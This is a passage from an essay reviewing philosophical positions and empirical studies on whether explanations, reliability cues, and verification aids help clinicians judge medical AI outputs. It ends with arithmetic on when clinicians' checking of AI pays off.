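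Durán uses a 2016 program to show why technical performance isn't enough. Two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, developed it to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.95 out of a possible 1. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, which suggests that it had picked up a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still argues that the program's output doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and facial features alone are no basis for a scientific claim about it.

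This makes reliabilism more demanding but also brings it closer to the view it opposes. Durán rejects the program because its grounds make no sense, and Amann and colleagues want clinicians to judge explanations in the same way. The program's grounds were obvious because it looked only at faces. With a chest X-ray, a model might be using the lungs, the patient's posture or a mark left by the machine, and someone applying Durán's standard may need an explanation method to find out which.

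Durán also stresses that an algorithm that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best judgement. However, disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

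Ferrario has since joined Durán in developing the theory. With Facchini, they propose a further indicator, complementarity, meaning that people and an AI do better together than either does alone. They treat evidence of complementarity as one reason among others to believe what such a team concludes. This would extend reliabilism from the AI system to the system and its user together, though a hospital would first need results for its own clinicians working with the AI.

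### Can an explanation be trusted?

Durán and Jongsma argue more directly against relying on explanations. Many explanation methods use a second algorithm to describe the first. A physician who sees an appealing heatmap or decision tree still needs a reason to think it represents what the first algorithm did. The second algorithm may ignore important variables or create misleading groups, and it is often just as hard to inspect. Explaining the second algorithm with another one would raise the same problem.

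*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, describes a dilemma in using a second model to explain the first. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, the first would already be understandable and nobody would need the second. If it differs, its explanations are unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful they are. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues therefore want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance. They exempt models simple enough to understand directly, so their argument doesn't apply to a short scoring rule that a clinician can work through by hand.

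The dilemma seems too hasty, because an incomplete explanation could still help clinicians find errors, just as a road map helps drivers even though it leaves out most of the landscape. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps without knowing exactly how faithful it is. Reliabilists face a regress too. Durán and Formanek want the methods that establish reliability to be reliable themselves, and admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

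Durán and Jongsma still see a use for explanations, suggesting that making an algorithm's workings more visible could be one more reliability indicator. They say that their theory doesn't require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out this apparent contradiction in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that their theory is a genuine alternative to transparency, which suggests that they regard explanations as optional evidence.

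### Drugs that work before anyone knows why

People who defend unexplained AI often compare it with drugs. Doctors used aspirin because it helped patients, many years before anyone understood how it worked. Véliz and colleagues accept the comparison up to a point, but note that aspirin's mechanism stays the same while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Evidence that an algorithm worked last year may therefore not apply to the current version.

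An unchanged algorithm can become unreliable too. Véliz and colleagues imagine a toxic factory that makes severe cancer more common in one postal district. An algorithm learns to favour a serious diagnosis for unclear scans from that district, which is right at first. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overdiagnose residents. Some may have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them, and this would be hard to tell afterwards from individual patients.

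An explanation that listed the patient's postal district might alert a clinician who knew about the factory. But Véliz and colleagues say that only randomized trials, not the reliability indicators, can reveal this kind of overtreatment. Such trials can compare patients' outcomes without anyone looking inside the algorithm, so their argument here is for better testing, not explanations. They also worry that people tend to overestimate automated systems, and they treat whether transparency would offer some protection as an open empirical question.

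### From a justified belief to a decision

Durán and Jongsma hold that testing a system beforehand doesn't remove the need for a clinician's judgement, because physicians can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To be safe, some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the output, so more evidence of the algorithm's accuracy may not settle their disagreement.

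Durán and Jongsma therefore say that physicians shouldn't follow even a reliable system blindly. They also think that much of the worry about patients' autonomy has little to do with opacity. If a system offers a single treatment, the patient lacks a choice whether or not anyone can explain the algorithm. They would have the system rank several suitable treatments, with information on risks and side effects, and have the physician explain what each would mean for the patient. Véliz and colleagues are less confident, because a ranking may contain judgements about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth that the patient and clinician can't examine.

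In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma go further and say that physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the quality of the input data. Clinicians would then have to check the output itself as well as deliberate about what to do with it. Durán and Jongsma don't say how a clinician should recognize an unreasonable output from a system whose workings are hidden. A physician could compare the output with their own diagnosis, but that helps only if the physician is good enough at the task.

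### The argument from superior performance

That last condition is becoming harder to meet. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on a study, published in *Science* in October, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. The cases were simulated, and both the AI and the physicians had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

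MAI-DxO does some checking of its own. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, a single underlying model plays five doctors. One ranks possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the reasoning for contradictions. One patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without this arrangement focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

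With a gap this large, a clinician's instinct to overrule the AI could do a lot of harm. Suppose a physician with the average score faces 100 of the hard cases. The physician would get about 64 wrong and the AI about 17. A physician who always preferred their own answer would therefore lose between 47 and 64 correct diagnoses and gain at most 17. Overruling the AI helps only if the physician can tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong.

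The study doesn't test whether physicians can do this, because no clinician checked the AI's answers. It compares physicians with the AI, rather than comparing the AI alone with physicians who use it. Physicians who saw the AI's reasoning might spot many of the 17 errors, or they might spot none and also reject correct answers. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would often refer cases this hard to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

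A high score for final diagnoses may also be a poor guide to performance on earlier steps. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* covers a study in which researchers gave 29 standardized cases to 21 general-purpose language models in 2025. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms. Newer models may do better. For a reliabilist, this means that the tests have to cover the task the clinician uses the system for, and clinicians often have to act before the final diagnosis is clear.

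### Reliability cues instead of explanations

A clinician could also see evidence about an output's reliability without seeing the model's reasons. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need help in judging how far to rely on each piece of advice. Some of the cues they propose describe the system in general, and others describe the output at hand. They name three examples:

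- A calibrated confidence score. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 outputs with 90% confidence are right.
- An out-of-distribution alert, which warns that the patient's data are unlike the data from which the model learned.
- Relevant reference cases, which the clinician can compare with the present patient.

These cues keep the clinician involved, as Amann and colleagues want, but they direct attention to whether the output is likely to be right. For the 101-year-old, an out-of-distribution alert could prompt the same doubt as the explanation did, without requiring the clinician to work out why her age mattered so much. It would also partly address the radiologist's complaint that the software never indicates when it is uncertain. Durán and Jongsma could accept such cues too, since they agree in their reply that uncertainty estimates can be used with other indicators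 to judge reliability.

The cues also have limits. A confidence score can be correct on average but misleading for a particular kind of patient. Suppose a system gives 90% confidence to 100 X-rays, 80 from a fixed machine and 20 from a portable one. If it is right about 76 of the first group and 14 of the second, it is right about 90 in total, which matches its stated confidence. But it is right about only 70% of the portable X-rays, and Bob would still see 90% when he looked at one of them. An alert for unusual data might not help, because portable X-rays could be common in the training data but harder to read. The hospital would have to check the scores separately for different groups, using patients whose diagnoses it already knows.

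### Where the three views part

The three views overlap more than a reader would expect from their slogans. None requires clinicians to accept every output, and all are consistent with the idea that developers should test a system before use. The table lists the questions on which they differ.

| Question | Check in use (Ferrario and Loi) | Judge the explanation (Amann and colleagues) | Test beforehand (Durán and Jongsma) |
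|---|---|---|---|
| Do explanations help clinicians tell wrong outputs from right ones? | Possibly, but experiments have to show it | Yes, mostly when the error is systematic | They may mislead, because the explanation can itself be wrong |
| Can a system's record justify believing one output? | It can help to justify checking less | Not by itself, if an explanation is available | Yes, although the output may still be wrong |
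| What should a clinician do after disagreeing with the AI? | Use whichever check helps, such as a colleague or an explanation | See whether the AI's reasons make clinical sense | Judge whether the output is reasonable, then weigh it with expertise and the patient's values |
| Who does most of the work of establishing reliability? | Developers at first, then clinicians as they use the system | Developers, with clinicians checking doubtful outputs | Developers, researchers and other experts |
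| Must clinicians be able to explain an output to answer for acting on it? | Not a condition of justified trust | Yes, where an explanation is possible | No, as with an MRI scanner |

Trials could show whether explanations help clinicians tell wrong outputs from right ones, but the result wouldn't force everyone to agree. If explanations didn't help, Amann and colleagues would lose their claim that explanations reveal false predictions, but they could still argue that patients are owed reasons. Durán and Jongsma could accommodate a positive result by adding explanations to their indicators, without changing their theory. The result matters most for Ferrario and Loi's view, because they value explanations during use only to the extent that they help a physician notice that the AI is wrong.

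## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs

Amann and colleagues expect explanations to expose some false predictions, while Ferrario and Loi leave the question to experiments. In three experiments that compared outputs with and without explanations, the explanations did little or nothing to help clinicians reject wrong outputs. Some other studies are more encouraging, especially one in which the display directed clinicians back to the patient's own data.

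### How an explanation-based check can fail

An explanation helps a clinician catch a wrong output only if it reflects what the model did and looks different when the output is wrong, and if the clinician notices the difference and interprets it correctly.

Suppose a model has learned to predict pneumonia in anyone over 80, and recognizes older patients' X-rays by their thin bones. An accurate heatmap would colour the bones, but an inaccurate one might colour the lungs and wrongly reassure the clinician that the model had used them. Language models have a similar problem with what Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanations, a model's own written reasons for its answer. These may read like a record of how the model reached the answer, but the model may have reached it some other way.

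Even an accurate explanation can look the same whether the output is right or wrong. If a model labels a shadow in the right lung as pneumonia, a heatmap of the areas that influenced the output will probably highlight that shadow. It would highlight the same shadow if the real cause were fluid from heart failure, so the heatmap doesn't show whether the label is correct.

The clinician also has to read the explanation correctly. In the earlier example of 100 disputed skin lesions, the dermatologist got 80 right instead of 60 by overruling the AI whenever the highlighted pixels fell outside the lesion. A dermatologist who noticed only half of these misplaced highlights, equally often for right and wrong outputs, would get 70 right. One who noticed none would get 60, however accurate the heatmaps were.

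### The experiment with biased models

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it. A randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, cast serious doubt on whether such review protects patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for that model highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

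The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part online. Each reviewed nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases had no AI input, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. Six included an AI's predictions, and one included advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), three of the six AI cases used biased predictions.

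Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of model, according to The Hospitalist and the university.

| | Prediction only (231 clinicians) | Prediction and heatmap (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who noticed that the model was using the patient's bones could have ignored its prediction and used their own reading, which would have restored their accuracy to roughly 73%. The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

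The experiment should have favoured explanations, because the errors were systematic, the kind Amann and colleagues thought explanations would expose, and the researchers chose heatmaps they considered obviously wrong. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice, but that the explanations "had seemingly no effect in mitigating clinicians' overreliance on biased AI".

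It isn't clear why the clinicians didn't react. Jabbour points out that they have to understand what a heatmap means before they can use it. Some may have looked at the heatmap without realizing that it could be evidence against the prediction. The participants were younger than average and saw these models only in a web survey, so clinicians who had used heatmaps for months might do better. The experiment does show that a hospital can't rely on heatmaps alone to help its staff catch a biased model's errors.

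Heatmaps don't seem to add much to a good model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (16%) as at low risk of bias, so much of the favourable evidence on explanations in imaging is weak.

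### Reasons in words

A language model can generate a description of the key findings and an argument linking them to a diagnosis. This gives a physician much more to examine than a heatmap does, but it also makes the physician more likely to believe a wrong answer.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which newer language models have since overtaken. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice. The last column of the table gives the share of radiologists' answers that matched the model's diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong. Where there are two figures,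 the share depended on whether the model's explanation was correct.

| Advice from the model | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Answers matching a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% or 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points | 63% or 80% |
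| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the model is right. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were much less likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis than those who saw a list of five diagnoses. They suggest that a long list may look complete and discourage physicians from thinking of other diagnoses.

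But the radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The advantage over a bare diagnosis seems to have come from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists accepting its correct diagnoses slightly more often. They accepted 94% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning contained errors and 91% when it didn't, so they may have been judging the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

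Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were right 94% of the time and those given a bare diagnosis 90%, but the difference was not significant. As they point out, this leaves out cases in which the format changed the model's answer, where its advice may have mattered most. The evidence about wrong diagnoses is also limited, because the model with step-by-step reasoning was wrong on only four cases, which gives 92 answers from 23 radiologists.

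Other researchers have deliberately given physicians wrong advice. In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group could consult error-free recommendations and the other received some with errors. Veeva's copy of the trial's registration lists 44 participants, all registered to practise in Pakistan. They had trained in using language models and evaluating their outputs. MedPath's copy describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

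The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases, and that physicians who received them averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group. The physicians could ignore the advice, so training and freedom to disagree evidently didn't fully protect them. Because both groups could read a language model's advice, the trial measures the harm from errors, not from persuasive wording. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, fluent, confident language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies the review identified tested this directly.

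Some evidence suggests that explanations make clinicians more likely to agree with an output, whatever the quality of the explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Whether expertise protects clinicians

Experienced clinicians should catch errors more easily because they know more that could contradict a bad output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that partly supports this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

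| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. The suggestions came without reasons, so the experts might have rejected more of the wrong ones if they could have checked the reasons behind them.

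In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians use AICare, a system that estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year or that a woman with a multiple pregnancy will give birth early. AICare plots the risk across the patient's visits and lists the test results that influenced the estimate most. Clicking on a result adds its history to the plot, and a language model summarizes the findings. Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with the same patient data but no AI.

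Screen recordings of 12 clinicians showed that the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for the three juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. Seniors took slightly longer with AICare than without it, while juniors seemed to finish faster with it. Zhu and colleagues call the seniors' approach "adversarial verification" because the seniors used the interface to challenge the model's logic. One chief physician spent considerable time on AICare's cluttered charts, comparing the system's logic with her own. Juniors tended to use the risk curve as a starting point for their own analysis.

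It is harder to tell whether the challenges helped. Zhu and colleagues had eight kidney clinicians each assess five cases with AICare and five without it. They were right in 29 of 40 assessments (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, which was not a significant difference. With AICare, the five seniors improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. With so few clinicians, this split could easily be chance, though it is also what we would expect if only experts could use the explanations well.

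These percentages also combine cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. The model was right on 80% of the test cases, so the seniors could have improved just by accepting its correct predictions. Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose significantly with AICare, which would be a concern if accuracy didn't rise too. The study is good evidence that experts will question a model when the interface makes this easy, but it doesn't yet show that they catch the model's errors.

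### Going back to the video

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a display for an AI that predicts cerebral palsy. The AI analyses a three-minute video of a baby's movements and returns a risk between 0 and 100%. Early diagnosis is difficult because there is no known biological marker, and specialists rely largely on trained observation. The team tried the system with three clinicians on nine infants. It showed the clinicians each prediction only after they had decided on treatment, to limit any effect on the infants' care.

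The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations, but interviews and mock-ups produced few useful answers, so they began by showing only a risk score and waited for questions. For the second infant, the AI gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs. Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether she and the model were "thinking alike".

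The developers then watched the clinicians disagree about another child. One clinician had noticed something and replayed a ten-second clip to her colleagues, who agreed with her by the third replay. This gave the team the idea of graphing the AI's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could find and rewatch the moments that raised the estimate. For the third infant, the estimates rose in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it appears alone.

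The only serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The AI gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a structured assessment of the infant's movements. The infant did not do very well on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

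The graph divides one output into many smaller ones but doesn't show why the model rated a clip as risky, so it isn't really an explanation. This may be why it was useful. The clinicians didn't have to interpret the model's workings, only to watch a few seconds of a baby moving, which they were already good at. The disagreement led them to gather more evidence instead of choosing between the AI's judgement and their own.

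But the study can't show that they caught a wrong output. Specialists can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only at one to two years of age, so nobody yet knew who was right about the eighth infant. Sporsem and colleagues also worry that clinicians may imagine the system reasons as they do. Hanne saw the clenched fist in the clip, but the model may have responded to something else. A clinician who believes the AI noticed the same fist may trust it too much, or may assume after a disagreement that they were wrong. Two of the paper's authors had been informants in the study, and one may benefit financially if the system reaches the market.

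### Making the answer easier to verify

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey of research by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations rarely allow people and an AI to do better together than either does alone, unless the explanations help people verify the answer. That condition could account for both the failure of heatmaps and the promise of the video graph. On this view, clinicians mainly need something that makes the answer quicker to check than to work out from scratch, rather than an account of how the model reached it.

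If an AI recommends a drug dose and cites a guideline that states the maximum, a doctor can check the recommendation in seconds by comparing the two. A heatmap over a lung usually doesn't help the doctor check the output, because the doctor still has to decide whether the highlighted area shows pneumonia, which was the original question.

Solomon and colleagues tested a form of verification with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four setups: no AI, the AI's label alone, the label with an optional heatmap, and the label with four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing the same condition. If the AI suggested fluid around the lung, for instance, the physician could compare the patient's X-ray with four examples of it. The researchers chose the X-rays for diagnosis so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

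| What physicians saw | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Label only | 64% | 27% |
| Label and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Label and similar cases | 69% | 27% |

The similar cases may have helped physicians accept correct labels, but they made no difference when the label was wrong. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with similar cases, but that figure covers only the X-rays that the AI labelled correctly. Across all the X-rays, accuracy would be about 55% with similar cases and about 52% with the label alone. This difference is uncertain because the margins of error were around 12 percentage points or more in each direction.

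The X-rays that the AI got wrong were also very hard for physicians, who were right on only 24% of them without AI. There were therefore few correct judgements for a wrong label to change, and physicians who distrusted a label often had no better answer.

The design may have contributed too. The system chose examples that matched the label rather than the patient. If it mislabeled an enlarged heart as fluid, it would retrieve four good examples of fluid. The physician could still notice that the patient's X-ray looked different, but would have no example of the correct diagnosis to compare it with. A fairer test of the hypothesis would include examples of the main alternatives. Sporsem and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller, in which the system offers evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one.

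Citations can also make an answer verifiable, since a physician can check whether the source supports the claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported the model's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again.

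The model was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% when they didn't. But some wrong answers also came with passages that seemed to support them, often because a passage dealt with the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

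| | Physician saw support in a passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians saw no support in the passages for the model's answer, they nearly always resisted wrong answers but also turned down two-thirds of the right ones. When they saw support, they accepted more of the right answers but also more of the wrong ones. The passages therefore changed how readily physicians accepted the model's answers without giving them a dependable way to tell right from wrong. The figures for wrong answers rest on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control which answers had good citations, so they can't show that apparent support caused physicians to accept wrong answers.

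The physicians reached the right answer in 141 of these 219 disagreements. If they had ignored the passages and always followed the model, they would have been right 171 times, but they would have accepted all 48 of its errors.

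## What clinicians do when the AI disagrees with them, and when checking pays

Checking an AI's outputs is better than accepting them only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians introduced at least as many errors as they corrected. Studies of radiologists at work describe how they handle disagreements with AI, and simple arithmetic shows how accurate clinicians' checks need to be.

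### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments, documented over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews.

The chest department used an AI tool to find lung nodules, some of which might be cancer. The breast department used one to find signs of cancer on mammograms. The children's department used one to estimate bone age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child who is growing slowly. All three tools had done well in published tests, but the first two marked the image and the third gave an age, all without giving reasons.

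The radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's output. In each department, the output differed from their judgement in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. In the chest and breast departments, this was usually because the tool had marked extra areas. Disagreements left the radiologists less certain, because they couldn't tell what the tool had responded to.

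Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses as a result. When the tool marked an area they had passed over, they zoomed in on it and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan. They changed the contrast to judge the area's size, shape and density, and compared the scan with earlier ones to see whether the area had grown. The tool marked three possible nodules that one radiologist, Dr T, hadn't reported. He examined each of them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist, Dr F, quickly recognized two marked areas as parts of bones that can look like nodules.

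Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the AI. They used the AI to find a place worth examining for themselves, as the Norwegian clinicians did when they replayed parts of a baby's video.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at a marked area and dismissed it. Each typically evaluated over 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case, and the tool marked many areas they had already judged harmless. "It isn't helping anybody," one said. They also ignored the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked, because they weren't willing to cancel a biopsy on that basis.

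The bone-age radiologists wondered why the tool disagreed with them, but they had little to examine. They worked from one X-ray and a textbook of standard images at one-year intervals, while the tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. Dr D judged one boy's bone age to be 8 or 9, and the tool put it close to 10. She rechecked the X-ray and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

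Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may determine whether professionals interrogate an AI's output: whether the tool can reduce their uncertainty, how much time pressure they are under, and how much they can examine with their other technology. A CT scan offers hundreds of images and many settings, while a hand X-ray offers one view. With only three departments, the study can't separate these factors. For example, the breast radiologists had less time than the chest radiologists but also thought less of their tool.

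The study also can't show that interrogation made diagnoses more accurate, because the patients' true outcomes were mostly unknown. In one breast case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague later judged it benign. The tool may have been right, but confirming this would have required following the patient for much longer.

### What clinicians report and what they do

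More recent interviews suggest the chest radiologists' approach is common. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), several radiologists described reading a chest X-ray, forming a preliminary diagnosis, consulting the AI, and then returning to the X-ray to compare it with the AI's output. An unexpected finding made them look again. These radiologists were also reading X-rays, so a CT scan's many views may not be essential for this kind of checking. It may matter more that the AI marks a particular area, which the bone-age tool at Urbanside didn't do.

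In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI contradicted their judgement about whether a patient had coronary artery disease. The most common answer was to order more tests. Others would consult a colleague or review the patient's records and earlier results. On average, the cardiologists would want to be 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before deciding against further action.

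Radiologists in another survey were even more reluctant to defer to the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) covers 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect bleeding inside the skull. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it disagreed.

These are all clinicians' descriptions of their own behaviour, and an experiment produced less reassuring results. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians chose between two treatments after seeing the results of a simulated clinical trial, and could change their choice after seeing a simulated model's predictions for that patient. When the model contradicted the trial, most physicians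 moved towards the treatment its predictions supported, often before seeing anything about how the model was developed or tested. Physicians who did see this information rated the model as more reliable, but most couldn't describe the validation procedures afterwards.

Some of these changes may have been sensible, because eight of the 12 patients would not have qualified for the trial. The physicians were also comparing one set of figures with another, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan. Clinicians may defer to the AI more easily when they cannot directly check a prediction.

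*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) contains the largest record of real disagreements. It covers 117,063 CT scans at an American hospital system before and after the introduction of an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it shows an alert and a heatmap over the suspicious area. Radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive outputs and 97% of its negative ones.

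They rejected about 30% of the positive outputs in the first year after the AI's introduction, but about 12% by the second. Perhaps they learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or perhaps they began checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent ground truth. The drop suggests that the bone-age radiologists at Urbanside, who had only recently started using their tool, might have treated it differently a few years later.

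The software also recorded when radiologists hovered over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's positive outputs. Agreement was 91% among those who did it for about 26% of alerts, and 81% among those who did it for about 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group tended to bypass the AI, while the last group examined its outputs and found reasons to reject some. If so, a hospital can't tell how carefully radiologists check the AI from how often they disagree with it.

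Follow-up scans are only weak evidence of who was right. After a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't detected, some patients had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of these later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### The break-even rate

According to Smithsonian Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz has pointed out that if an AI is more reliable than a skilled radiologist, the radiologist's job becomes finding a few wrong outputs among many right ones. Even a careful clinician can then easily do more harm than good.

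Suppose an AI gives 1,000 outputs and 95% of them are right. A clinician checks them all, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones. This fixes 30 of the 50 errors but introduces about 48 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. If the clinician overturned only 2% of the right outputs, they would add only 19 errors, and accuracy would rise to about 96%.

To find the point at which checking starts to pay, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, and s the share of right outputs that the clinician overturns. Checking increases the number of correct decisions if

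c(1 − a) > sa

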